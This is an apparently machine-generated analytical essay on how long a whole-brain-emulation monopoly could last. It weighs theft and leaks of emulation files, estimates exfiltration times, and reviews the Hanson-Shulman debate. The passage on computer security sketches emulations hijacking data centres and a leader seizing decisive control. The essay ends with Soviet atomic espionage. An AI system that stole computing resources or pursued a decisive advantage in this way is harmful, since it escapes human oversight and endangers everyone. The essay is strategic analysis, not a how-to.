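# Theft and leaks as limits on a brain emulation monopoly

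## What a brain emulation monopoly consists of and how it could end

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind as software. Researchers would record the structure of one brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the recording, and run it on hardware powerful enough for the model to remember, reason and work as that person would. Nobody has done this with a human brain. The first project to succeed would own a file that could do a skilled worker's job, and could run as many copies as it had computers for. If one actor had the only working human emulation, how long would it be before someone else had one?

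Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) distinguished emulation from simulation in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap. A simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the writing style very well, but it will probably produce a made-up answer to a question about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

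Sandberg and Bostrom also distinguished levels of success. An emulation might show only the behaviour typical of any human, keep most of one person's memories and skills, or do everything that some ordinary human job requires. The monopoly that matters commercially and militarily is over emulations that can do such a job.

Making a brain emulation takes three steps. In the scanning step, technicians chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with electron microscopes. In the interpretation step, software aligns the images, traces each neuron through them and finds the synapses (the contacts between neurons). People correct the errors, and modellers then assign each cell and synapse its electrical behaviour. Inferring that behaviour from structure is still an unsolved problem. In the simulation step, computers run the resulting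 model, updating the state of every neuron and synapse, typically once per tenth of a millisecond of brain time. The emulation also needs a simulated body and environment, as Eth and colleagues point out in a 2013 paper that 80,000 Hours' *Whole brain emulation* summarises, but Sandberg and Bostrom expected these to need only a tiny fraction of the computing power that the simulated brain needs.

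They hypothesized that builders need a complete list of the brain's parts and the local rules by which the parts change from moment to moment, but not a theory of how the parts add up to intelligence. If they are right, a thief doesn't need the theory either, which matters a good deal for security.

None of this is close to happening. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a project, announced in November 2026, to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people over five years. The project uses magnetic resonance imaging and magnetoencephalography, which average over large numbers of neurons, so its product would be a simulation in the sense above. Nobody has even a synapse-level wiring map of a whole human brain. All the evidence on how long an emulation monopoly would last is therefore indirect. It comes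 from other technologies that only one actor once had, from AI models, whose weights (learned numbers) are also files, and from the data and code that brain researchers produce today.

### What the owner holds

The first successful project would own six kinds of thing, and a thief could copy only some of them.

| Asset | Can a thief copy it as a file? | What a thief who had only this would still lack |
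|---|---|---|
| Scanner (microscopes and tissue-handling machinery) | No, only its designs | A brain to scan, the emulation software, computers, people to run the process |
| Raw scan (unprocessed images of one brain) | In principle, but its size is prohibitive | The interpretation step, the emulation software, computers |
| Runnable emulation (one brain's state, ready to start) | Yes | The emulation software and computers |
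| Emulation software (neuron models and simulator code) | Yes, easily | A processed scan or a runnable emulation, and computers |
| Computers | No | Every file |
| Skilled staff | No | The files and the machines |

Producing a runnable emulation accounts for nearly all of the cost, and copying it costs very little. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that imaging one human brain by electron microscopy within a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes working in parallel, and they compare the facility needed to a modern semiconductor factory. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) extrapolated that mapping a human brain's wiring by that method would cost $20 trillion to $59 trillion. The figure is scaled up from a mouse estimate in which human proofreading of the traced neurons took over 97 per cent of the budget, and it is already dated. Zanichelli and colleagues report that an automated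 system called PATHFINDER raised proofreading throughput 84-fold on good images. But even if a project cut the cost a thousandfold, it would still spend tens of billions of dollars on an emulation that an intruder could copy for the price of the disks.

An intruder could copy the emulation file but not the computer needed to run it. The largest attempt that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, by Lu and colleagues, simulated 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,012 graphics processors and ran between 65 and 119 times slower than a living brain. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that running a moderately detailed human emulation in real time would require a cluster close in capability to Colossus, which the AI company xAI built from 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Only governments, large AI and cloud companies, and anyone who can rent from them without raising suspicion could therefore run a stolen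 emulation, though a criminal group without a cluster could still sell the file.

The emulation software is more important than its size suggests, because it would contain the rules for predicting a cell's behaviour from its structure, which researchers lack today. A rival that already had a scanner and a scanned volunteer might lack only those rules. A thief with no scanner would also need the runnable emulation.

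Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, or perhaps 5,000 including neighbouring fields. Much of what these specialists know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill that documents don't convey, such as how to stain a block of tissue evenly or which imaging faults will ruin the tracing later. A thief would need that skill to make a second emulation from a new brain, but running the first one requires engineers who can operate a large cluster, and they are much easier to hire.

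### Four ways to lose a monopoly

An emulation monopoly exists while only one actor can run human emulations. It ends when a second actor can run one, no matter whose brain was emulated. The four ways this can happen are theft, leaks, reverse engineering and independent invention.

Theft is deliberate taking by an outsider who breaks in or an insider who copies files for someone else. A leak is a release by accident, or by a person with legitimate access who was not working for a rival. An engineer who sells the runnable emulation to a foreign government commits theft, but posting it online out of a belief that no company should own a mind is a leak. Thieves have a reason not to share what they took, so theft may leave two holders, whereas a public leak immediately makes the emulation available to everyone with enough computers to run it.

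Reverse engineering means working out how to rebuild something from an example of it or from its behaviour. For emulations, it is mostly a way of completing a partial theft or leak, because behaviour alone looks like a poor route to an emulation. As the diary example shows, what a person writes or says carries far less information than it would take to specify the brain that produced it. A rival who hired the emulated worker for a year and kept every transcript could train an imitation that might be good enough to compete for some jobs, but it would not be an emulation. Someone with a copy of the runnable emulation file but not its software would have a complete example to study, and could try to work out the format and the missing neuron models.

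With independent invention, a rival reaches the same result through its own research, using its own scanner and volunteer. This is the most expensive route because the rival has to assemble all six assets. It is also the only route that the owner's security does not slow.

Real cases would mix these routes. A rival that hires the owner's former staff gains their tacit knowledge, which speeds up independent invention, but if the new hires bring files with them, it is also theft. A rival halfway through its own programme might steal only the software and save years of work.

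A monopoly is also different from a lead, which is the time by which one actor is ahead of the next. If a government steals the only runnable emulation and starts it, the monopoly ends that day. But the original owner can still scan more people, correct faults in the software and use more computers, while the government has one person's mind and no means of emulating another. The owner's lead may therefore last for years. A project with a long lead can also have almost no monopoly. If spies took the wiring map and the software during development, a rival might start its first emulation within weeks of the owner, even if the owner had been years ahead in research. So even if the first project would stay ahead for a long time, it might not remain the only one with an emulation.

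### How large the files are

Whether anyone can carry off an emulation depends partly on its size, which depends on how much biological detail it must include. Sandberg and Bostrom describe eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules to quantum physics. They informally asked workshop participants which level would be enough, and the answers centred on levels 4 to 6. A level 4 model tracks individual neurons, their firing and the state of each synapse. The roadmap estimates that this needs 8,000 terabytes, based on 8 bytes for each of 10<sup>15</sup> connections. Level 5 adds ion channels and voltages in many small compartments of each cell, and needs 10,000 terabytes. Level 6 adds the concentrations of chemicals in those compartments, and needs a million terabytes. A level 3 model, which represents groups of neurons by their average activity, would need only 50 terabytes, but few participants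 thought it would be enough.

Later work is consistent with the middle of this range. In *On human nanoscale synaptome*, Nowinski (2024) calculated the space needed to list every synapse in a brain of 86 billion neurons. The list would take about 0.4 to 2 petabytes (a petabyte is 1,000 terabytes) with 1,000 synapses per neuron, and about 4 to 20 petabytes with 10,000, depending on whether it includes positions and sizes. Zanichelli and colleagues give a wider range for a stored human wiring map, from 1 petabyte to 100 exabytes (an exabyte is 1,000 petabytes), depending on compression. They also estimate that the brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses. The roadmap's level 4 figure assumes 1,000 trillion. With 100 trillion, the same file would take 800 terabytes.

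The roadmap's appendix lists a much larger storage requirement for a detailed model, 1.12 × 10<sup>28</sup> bits, which Zanichelli and colleagues repeat as the upper bound. This figure is probably a mistake, because the stated inputs of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons, 10<sup>4</sup> compartments per neuron and 14 bytes per compartment multiply to 1.12 × 10<sup>17</sup> bits, or 14 petabytes.

Raw scans of a whole human brain would take up far more space than a compact emulation. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published images of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than a millionth of a brain. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these images take up over 1.4 petabytes, about as much as a compact emulation of the whole brain. Multiplying by the brain's volume of some 1.3 million cubic millimetres gives a little under 2 zettabytes, or 2 million petabytes. Zanichelli and colleagues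 get 2 to 2.8 zettabytes from the imaging resolution, and *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* also gives about 2 million petabytes.

Now suppose an intruder has a connection out of the building that carries 10 gigabits per second and can keep it full. That is 1.25 gigabytes per second, so a terabyte takes 800 seconds. The rest follows by multiplication:

| Data | Size | Transfer time |
|---|---|---|
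| A large AI model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes |
| Emulation at level 3 | 50 terabytes | 11 hours |
| A very compact emulation | 100 terabytes | 22 hours |
| Whole-brain wiring map, low estimate | 1 petabyte | 9 days |
| Raw images of one cubic millimetre | 1.4 petabytes | 13 days |
| Emulation at level 4 | 8 petabytes | 74 days |
| Emulation at level 5 | 10 petabytes | 93 days |
| Emulation at level 6 | 1 exabyte | 25 years |
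| Raw whole-brain scan | 2 zettabytes | about 51,000 years |

The 100-terabyte case is optimistic for the thief. It corresponds to about five bits for each of the 164 trillion synapses in the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, and leaves out the rest of the brain. Five bits is the top of one theoretical range that the roadmap cites for a synapse's storage capacity.

The asset exposed to theft is the compact runnable file, because the raw scan is too large to steal. Zanichelli and colleagues say researchers have compressed scans by a factor of 128 without spoiling the later tracing, but even then the transfer would take about 400 years. A faster line helps only inside the building. At the 13 petabits per second that Google has demonstrated within a data centre, the uncompressed 2 zettabytes would move in two weeks. The thief would also need to store the scan. Zanichelli and colleagues cite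 an estimate of 16 zettabytes for all the digital storage available in the world in 2025, and one uncompressed scan would fill an eighth of that. At the disk price of $11 per terabyte used in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), storing 2 zettabytes would cost $22 billion.

Carrying the runnable file out on hard drives may be better than sending it over the network. Fifty 20-terabyte drives hold a petabyte and fit in a couple of suitcases, while a level 4 emulation at the roadmap's full size needs 400 drives and a van. An insider with physical access could be quicker than a hacker who has to hide 74 days of continuous traffic.

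A level 6 emulation would be much harder to steal. It would take up an exabyte, which would take 25 years to send over the line or 50,000 drives to store. The workshop's range of plausible levels runs from 4 to 6, so how exposed an emulation would be is partly an open question in neuroscience. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that the first emulations might need more detail than later ones, because nobody would yet know which details could safely be left out. If so, the file would be hardest to steal when it was new, and each simplification that made it cheaper to run would also make it easier to steal.

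## The debate over how long the first emulation project could stay ahead

The fullest argument about the first emulation project was on a blog in November 2008. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described how such a project might unfold, and Carl Shulman, who studies the risks of advanced AI, replied the same day. Hanson thought the first team would be hardly more than a year ahead of the second, but Shulman thought a lead of that size could be enough to take control of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), a book about whether one machine intelligence could suddenly outgrow everyone else, reprints the posts and both men's comments.

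### Hanson's scenario

In his post "Emulations Go Foom", Hanson argues that the exclusive right to make an emulation that costs less to run than a human worker's wage would be worth many trillions of dollars, so even a trillion-dollar project with a one-in-a-hundred chance of success might be worthwhile for society. He doubts that anyone could raise the money, because investors hear crazy claims from too many clever-sounding people to believe this one. He expects the race to start when an attempt with those odds costs less than a billion dollars, with dozens of groups taking part. Few investors tolerate a decade of losses, so most groups would fail within ten years and show the others what to avoid. Eventually one group would have a sane, cooperative emulation that could hold a conversation.

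Hanson found it hard to see how the first team to succeed could be "much more than a year ahead" of the next. He said the lead would depend on how many workable methods there were. If there were many, each team would probably have picked a different one, and the losers would have to re-equip before they could copy the winner, but he couldn't imagine that many methods. He also expected news of a success, even a very expensive one, to bring enormous investment into the race.

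The number of rivals supports this conclusion less than it seems to. Suppose fifty groups each have an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of success. There is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one succeeds and about a 9 per cent chance that two or more do, so in roughly three-quarters of the cases where anyone succeeds, only one group does. A close second is likely only if the groups' chances are linked, either because they all draw on the same published science and the same cheaper equipment, or because the losers can find out what the winner did.

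Hanson puts most weight on leaks, a term he uses more broadly than the earlier definition, for any way in which competitors learn about each other's work. That would include a conference talk, a newly hired engineer or a rumour about which method succeeded. In another post, "Friendliness Factors", he lists fifteen things that affect how far the best competitor pulls away from the rest. Leaks reduce the gap because rivals copy the best design, and shared technical standards reduce it further because they help rivals understand and use what they hear. He thinks humans got so far ahead of other animals mainly because their innovations could hardly leak to other species, while farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads because their innovations could leak to other people.

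Shulman objected that organisations often keep technical secrets for at least a few months. He mentioned Google, the hedge fund Renaissance, and armed forces whose staff believed in the cause. Hanson replied that he had never said secrets are never kept, only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees. That is surely true, but a project could leak far more than that and still keep its method secret for five years. Hanson bases his figure of one year on his sense of how few methods there are and how fast money would arrive. He gives no example of a comparable project whose rivals caught up in that time.

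In the next stage of the scenario, the winning team has an emulation that costs too much to be useful. It tries many shortcuts, checking each time that the emulation stays sane. Hanson expects the team to cut the cost by several orders of magnitude quite easily. He expects further savings to be much harder and to come mostly from many small improvements. The team starts selling when an emulated worker costs well below the wage of some profession whose members the team can scan. Selling makes leaks more likely, but Hanson thinks the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators and customers would then take months or years to accept the product. In the meantime, another team might be first to market, and a third might be first to reach very low costs.

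James Miller, another economist, added a version in which the first emulation is even less useful. A team with $300 million would rent computers instead of buying them, and could use about $3 billion worth if it needed only a thousand hours of off-peak time for its demonstration. Its emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. It would do no useful work, but it would show every government what was coming, and Miller expected governments to respond by spending trillions. In his version, the first team has a monopoly only on a demonstration, and has probably lost it by the time emulations are cheap enough to matter.

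### Which ingredient arrives last

Miller's first emulation is slow because he assumes that someone builds it as soon as computers are barely good enough, which need not happen. In the conference talk *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) listed fast computers, fine-grained scanning and good neuron models as the three ingredients. The last to arrive determines when the first emulation is built, how much the first team can do on the first day, and what its rivals still lack.

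In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) tried to estimate the order in which computing power, scanning and neuron models would be ready. A Monte Carlo model draws its uncertain inputs at random many times and counts the outcomes. In each of 100,000 runs, Sandberg drew a level of biological detail, centred on detailed electrical models of neurons, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. He fitted a curve that eventually levels off to historical computing prices, and used it to find the year when the budget would buy enough computing power. Serious scanning research began at a random date within 30 years and typically took about another ten. Work on the neuron models began on the same date, but its finishing time varied much more. The first emulation arrived when all three were ready.

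He then repeated the exercise with an older set of computing prices, and again with prices that fall exponentially and never level off.

| Version of the model | Median arrival | Middle half of arrival dates | Runs in which computers never suffice | Last ingredient to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | Computing 56%, neuron models 35%, scanning 8% |
| Older price data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | Computing 32%, neuron models 51%, scanning 17% |
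| Exponential price fall | 2115 | 2101–2129 | None | Computing in most runs |

The dates apply only to runs in which an emulation arrives. Sandberg warned that they mostly restate his own guesses, and the table supports this, since changing the price curve moves the median by half a century and changing the data set reverses the order of the two main bottlenecks. In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson criticized the earlier version of the model, which used older prices, for assuming that computing costs will permanently stop falling and that project budgets will never grow. He found both assumptions wildly implausible. Removing the price floor doesn't by itself make emulations arrive sooner, because Sandberg's plain exponential follows the slow long-run trend. Sandberg noted that with a steeper exponential, scanning and neuron models would set the date more often.

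Sandberg's model is more useful for judging how abruptly emulations would arrive. It measures this by "overshoot", the number of emulations that a million dollars' worth of computing could run on the day the last ingredient arrives. He estimated that emulations start to compete with human workers at an overshoot of about one. If computing power comes last, overshoot can't exceed one, because somebody builds the emulation as soon as a budget of between $1 million and $1 billion will just buy it. If scanning or neuron models come last, overshoot can be much higher, because computers have been getting cheaper in the meantime. Overshoot stays below 1,000 in the densest part of Sandberg's results, but a quarter of the results reach several billion or more, and a tenth reach 10<sup>16</sup> or more. Sandberg wasn't sure how seriously to take the extreme cases.

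If computing power is the last requirement to be met, everyone gets plenty of warning, because researchers will already have emulated smaller animals. The team that can pay for the biggest computer finishes first, followed by whichever team can pay next. If computing prices halve every two years, a rival with half the winner's budget is two years behind, and one with a tenth is between six and seven years behind, unless they raise more money. The monopoly could therefore last longer than Hanson's, but it would cover only a handful of slow, expensive workers.

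If neuron models are the last part of the technology to be developed, the breakthrough might come after years of little apparent progress. A monopoly would be most valuable in this case, because the first team could immediately run a large workforce of emulations. But the missing piece would also be easiest to steal, because rivals might already have scanned brains and large computers and need only the neuron models, which would fit on a laptop.

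If scanning is the last of the required technologies to be developed, Sandberg expects a few brains to serve as templates for many emulations. A rival would need either its own scanner or a copy of one runnable emulation, and the copy is far cheaper.

Since 2014, computing has become less likely to be the last ingredient. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a moderately detailed emulation to run in real time on a cluster like Colossus, and AI companies already own such machines. Their budgets also far exceed Sandberg's $1 billion ceiling. *Will Whole Brain Emulation Matter for the AI Transition?*, a recent memo that draws on the same report, names scanning and "functionalization" (working out how each cell behaves from the scan) as the two things emulation requires. If emulations need much more chemical detail, computing could still be the bottleneck. Otherwise, an abrupt arrival now looks more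 likely than Sandberg's main version implied.

According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, however, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected a slower takeoff from emulations than from other routes to human-level AI, because emulation needs massive investment in recording and scanning hardware. The need for this hardware is a good reason to expect slow progress toward the first emulation and slow scanning of new people afterwards, but it doesn't slow the copying of the first emulation.

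### Shulman's case for a decisive lead

Shulman's reply, "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", starts at the point where an emulated worker first costs less than the wage it can earn. The project can now emulate the skilled workers who improve emulations, and running another copy of one of its own engineers is cheaper than hiring an outsider. It can also run a copy at high speed until the copy has learned an unfamiliar subject, then duplicate it many times. From then on, progress depends on how much hardware the project has rather than how many experts it can recruit.

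In Shulman's small model, *s* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years spent on improving emulations, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. Knowledge grows at the rate d*s*/d*t* = *h* × *e*, and *e* depends on *s* because research lets the same hardware run more emulations. Shulman argued that only a very specific relation between *e* and *s* would give steady doubling, and that ten times the hardware would turn steady growth into an explosion.

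The equation supports a weaker conclusion. With ten times the hardware, a project reaches any given level of *e* in a tenth of the time, but whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how *e* responds to *s*. Suppose the project starts with 10,000 researcher-years of knowledge and enough hardware for 100,000 emulated researchers. If *e* rises in proportion to *s*, the same hardware can run about 22,000 times as many researchers a year later. If *e* rises only with the square root of *s*, it can run six times as many. A one-year lead is large in both cases but overwhelming only in the first. If, as Hanson expects, easy savings come before hard ones, the leader would race ahead and then slow down, giving rivals time to find the easy savings too.

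In the model, a thief who takes the current emulation software gets the leader's *e* without putting in the researcher-years, and after that the side with more hardware improves faster. A government with more hardware than a start-up could therefore steal its software and overtake it, even if the start-up had been years ahead in research.

Shulman described two ways of getting the hardware. A government could assign a large share of the country's server farms to the project, which he thought would run many millions of copies at human speed immediately. A private firm could sell its emulations' work, such as writing books and computer games, composing music or serving customers by phone, without giving anyone outside the files. It could also approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives in secret. But Shulman thought it absurd to expect a firm to get that far without interference,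 because a government that learned of the technology would use national security law to seize it.

Hanson answered that Shulman had made a basic economic mistake. Selling a product for more than it costs makes its owner rich, but anyone rich can pay for research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and Hanson's main opponent in the wider debate, objected that the leader gets its emulated researchers wholesale while others pay retail. Hanson replied that the leader also bears an opportunity cost, the income an owner gives up by using something instead of selling it. Suppose an emulated engineer costs $20,000 a year to run and would rent for $200,000. An owner who keeps the engineer for its own research gives up the $200,000 that a rival would pay. Hanson added that if buying from oneself were such an advantage, firms would all join giant cooperatives, whereas real conglomerates usually do better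 when broken up.

This works once there is a rental market. Shulman's claim is about the period before that, when no rival can get an emulated engineer at any price. He pointed out that the only firm that knows a cost-effective design gets a far higher return on research spending than anyone else can. Miller replied that a rival with good prospects could borrow as much as it wanted, so the leader would have no financial advantage. But the rival would be borrowing to pay for human staff and computers, and only the leader could turn computers into staff, so Shulman has the stronger argument on this narrower point. Hanson is right that keeping the engineers in-house is expensive for the leader, and may well be too expensive for a firm with impatient shareholders.

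Hanson and Shulman both thought that putting emulations on the market would endanger the monopoly. Hanson expected the owner to sell anyway, but Shulman expected the owner to wait, because intellectual property rights are insecure and every further improvement made under the monopoly would raise the value of what the owner had.

They also assumed that no other form of machine intelligence would play a part, which now looks doubtful. Hanson said in the comments that his scenario leaves out all the others. Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) generally thought that emulations, if they come at all, will probably arrive in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what people can). If AGI comes first, rivals would already have AI researchers that they could copy as freely as the leader copies its emulated engineers. The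 first emulation project would still have a monopoly on emulations, but it would get much less of a research advantage from it, and rivals could use their AI systems to work on an emulation of their own.

### How much a few months could be worth

Shulman and Armstrong developed the point about short leads in a 2011 extended abstract on arms races. They wrote about AI in general, but their reasoning also applies to brain emulation. A state might work for years to gain a few months of sole access to advanced systems, then use those systems to speed up its research. Rivals only a few months behind could then be many generations of technology behind. Shulman and Armstrong thought a lead of that size was much more likely to let a state safely disarm a nuclear-armed rival than a lead of a single generation of weapons.

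The number of months in a generation depends on how fast the emulations run. At a thousand times human speed, a figure Shulman used in 2008, each emulated researcher would do 83 years of work in a month. At a tenth of human speed, as Miller imagined, each would do five weeks of work in a year. In his 2012 talk, Hanson assumed that cost would rise roughly in proportion to speed, so a thousandfold speed-up would need about a thousand times the computing power for every emulation. A project whose first emulation fills a cluster like Colossus can't buy that much. A short lead is therefore decisive only if the first team has already made its emulations much cheaper to run, or if scanning or neuron models arrived last and left the team with far more computing power than its first emulation needs.

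Hanson's own growth estimates make a one-year lead look larger than he suggested. In the same talk, he said that an economy of copyable workers could double every month or week, compared with about every 15 years now. A leader that grew alone for a year, doubling monthly, would be 4,096 times its original size when the second team started. Hanson avoided this result by assuming that growth spreads through trade and that customers take months or years to adapt. He didn't test those assumptions in the talk, because he deliberately started after the transition. He did allow that the first emulations might gain a lasting advantage by filling many niches and building up experience.

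Shulman and Armstrong used the history of nuclear weapons as evidence on whether a rival would be months behind or only days. The first five nuclear powers held their first tests in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, three to eight years apart. They noted that the Soviet Union had spied extensively on the American programme and that Britain had taken part in it, so rivals can be years behind even with a great deal of help. But a country with stolen bomb designs still had to produce the bomb material, whereas a country with a stolen emulation and its software needs only a large computer, which it may already own. The test dates are therefore much better evidence about a rival that has to build its own scanner than about one that steals an emulation.

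The scanning stage resembles a bomb programme in being hard to hide. Shulman and Armstrong worried that states could not verify an AI treaty, because AI research needs only skilled people and computers, while bombs need rare materials and large special equipment. Scanning would also need large special equipment, in the form of a plant with tens of thousands of electron microscopes. Rivals would probably see the plant years in advance and know where to spy.

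### Why computer security could decide the outcome

Shulman's private firm keeps its monopoly because outsiders can buy the emulations' work but can't access the files. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, made that kind of security their central question and concluded that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in computing time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time is ultimately easy to steal.

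Someone who steals an emulation also needs computers to run it, and few thieves own a large enough cluster. An intruder who can take over other people's machines doesn't need to own one. Stolen computing time also becomes much more valuable once emulations exist. Today an intruder who hijacks a data centre can use it to send spam or mine cryptocurrency. With a runnable emulation, the same intruder could use it to run a workforce, which could include emulations skilled at breaking into other data centres.

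If attackers always win, the monopoly would be short, since somebody would copy the files soon after the first emulation ran, or even before. But the balance between the many holders might not be stable. Whoever was best at intrusion could take over the others' computers, run more copies on them and use those copies to take over still more. The leader would know that it might lose everything overnight, so it would have a reason to use its advantage immediately, and its rivals would have the same reason to strike first. Easy theft could therefore end one monopoly and soon produce another with a different owner. If computers were secure, a state that was behind would keep its machines and could wait for its own scientists to catch up.

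Eckersley and Sandberg also thought the order of research matters. They considered emulation safer if it comes sooner, while computers are slow enough to make its effects gradual. Sandberg's model gives little or no overshoot in that case. With clusters like Colossus already running, some of that safety may already be lost, and more is lost each year that computers improve while scanning and neuron models lag. With less confidence, Eckersley and Sandberg suggested that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start.

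Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on secrecy also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If so, they thought openness would make the technology safer, because many groups could start at about the same time and each could keep control of its own machines. If insecurity is deep and unavoidable, openness might be more dangerous, because publication would help every capable intruder. They pointed to some arguments that computers can be secured, and tentatively recommended open scientific methods and open-source software.

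Eckersley and Sandberg need a stronger claim than they make to get from "can probably be secured" to "should be open". Let *p* be the probability that computers can be secured, *G* the benefit of openness if they can, and *L* the harm if they can't. Openness is the better bet only when *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*. If the harm would be four times the benefit, *p* has to exceed 80 per cent, but Eckersley and Sandberg say only that computers "may" be securable. Publication is also irreversible, whereas a closed project can publish later, when it knows more about how well defenders are doing. The recent record of stolen and leaked AI models is already better evidence than anyone had in 2013.

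Two considerations favour openness more than the inequality suggests. If attackers always win, a closed project doesn't stay closed, so the realistic alternative to publishing the software is that only the most skilled thieves have it. That makes *L* smaller. If defenders win, openness is safest and also makes the most difference, because a closed project could otherwise keep its monopoly for a long time. *G* is then large if one thinks such a monopoly dangerous.

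Eckersley and Sandberg recommended open methods and software, which don't include the file of any person's mind. Public neuron models would let anyone with a scanner make emulations. A thief who stole a single runnable emulation would also already have the program to run it. The case for openness is therefore good until somebody has a runnable emulation, and much weaker afterward.

### Where the authors disagree

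Hanson and Shulman could both be right about the timing. Hanson's year is the time until a second team has an emulation, and Shulman's argument works with a lead of that length if the leader's emulated researchers achieve enough during it. Their disagreement is therefore about how quickly research runs into diminishing returns. Hanson expected the problems left after the easy gains to be "very hard to crack", though he allowed that a society made enormously wealthy by emulations might solve them. Shulman asked whether they would still be so hard for a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann working at a thousand times human speed.

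Hanson and Shulman also had different owners in mind for the first emulation project. Hanson imagined a firm that wants revenue, chooses people to scan for their sanity and earning power, and treats emulations like any other technology that lowers costs. He told Shulman that the technology was nothing like nuclear weapons, "which are only good for war". Shulman imagined a government, or a firm that a government is about to take over, that scans people it can trust to stay loyal as copies. He doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. A government would depend less on the early sales that Hanson counted on to spread the technology.

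Eckersley and Sandberg disagree with Shulman about whether it helps for more parties to have the technology. They tentatively favour spreading it, provided that computers can be secured. In 2008 Shulman feared that a state that released its methods would give other states the chance to seize control first. He preferred treaties backed by inspection, and thought the alternative was to trust the motives of whoever was in the lead.

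The private firm in Shulman's argument is safe only as long as nobody copies its files, and Eckersley and Sandberg doubt that anyone can count on that. Hanson's estimate of a year applies mainly to rivals who hear what worked and then build their own emulation. A rival that copied the leader's files would need only enough time to get them out of the building, which could take a day for a very compact emulation, and then get them running.

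## The United States nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The atomic bomb is the best-documented case of a technological monopoly that spies helped to end. The United States exploded its first bomb in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union exploded one on 29 August 1949, about 49 months later. Soviet agents had been collecting American and British atomic bomb research since 1941, and the first Soviet bomb was a copy of the Nagasaki bomb. The agents obtained instructions for building a bomb rather than a finished one, so the case applies mainly to rivals who stole the methods for brain emulation but would still have to scan a brain.

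A bomb needs some kilograms of a material whose atoms split in a chain reaction, and the two practical choices are uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest. Separating it took about 60 per cent of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme. Plutonium is cheaper, because a nuclear reactor makes it out of ordinary uranium and chemists can then extract it. A uranium-235 bomb can use a gun to fire one piece into another, but plutonium would start to react too early. The designers therefore used implosion, in which shaped explosive charges (lenses) surround a ball of plutonium and squeeze it evenly from all sides, with a small source of neutrons (the initiator) at its centre.

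### What Soviet spies took

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2022) listed the main pieces of information that Soviet agents obtained. The entries for Hall and Koval come from his separate list of the most important spies.

| Date | Spy | What the Soviet Union learned |
|---|---|---|
| September 1941 | John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister | A summary of the MAUD report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was possible |
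| Early 1942 | Several | The United States, Britain and Germany were all working on a bomb |
| March 1943 | Possibly Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British programme | Reactors could run on natural uranium and would make plutonium, which would work in a bomb |
| October 1944 | Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory | A description of the implosion bomb and ways to purify plutonium |
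| February 1945 | Possibly Donald Maclean, a British diplomat | The United States and Britain were buying up the world's uranium |
| March 1945 | Unknown | Implosion could be a useful technique |
| Probably 1945 | George Koval, a radiation officer at Oak Ridge, where the uranium plants were | Details of initiators |
| September 1945 | David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos | Details of the lenses and the initiator |
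| October 1945 | Fuchs, by then at Los Alamos | Very detailed information on the implosion bomb |

Some of the dates are uncertain. Hall's description oddly comes five months before the report that implosion might be useful. In a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, Mackenzie and Spinardi date Fuchs's sketch and measurements of the bomb to June 1945, before anyone had tested it. It's also unclear who supplied the material from spring 1943. Ord attributes 237 summaries of secret papers to an unidentified physicist code-named Perseus, but Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, reports a growing consensus among scholars that Perseus never existed.

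The items from 1943 were short but very useful. A reactor needs a moderator, a material such as graphite that slows neutrons so that they split more atoms. Soviet physicists had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, and in 1940 they worked out that these would need uranium with extra uranium-235, which they couldn't make. In 1943 spies reported that the Americans and British were working on reactors that used natural uranium. Knowing only that a solution existed, the physicists looked at the problem again and almost immediately found the answer, which is to space lumps of uranium in a regular lattice inside the moderator.

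Soviet scientists also hadn't thought of plutonium. American physicists published the discovery of neptunium, which decays into plutonium, in 1940, but the Soviet programme found the article only three years later, after its spies had explained why it mattered.

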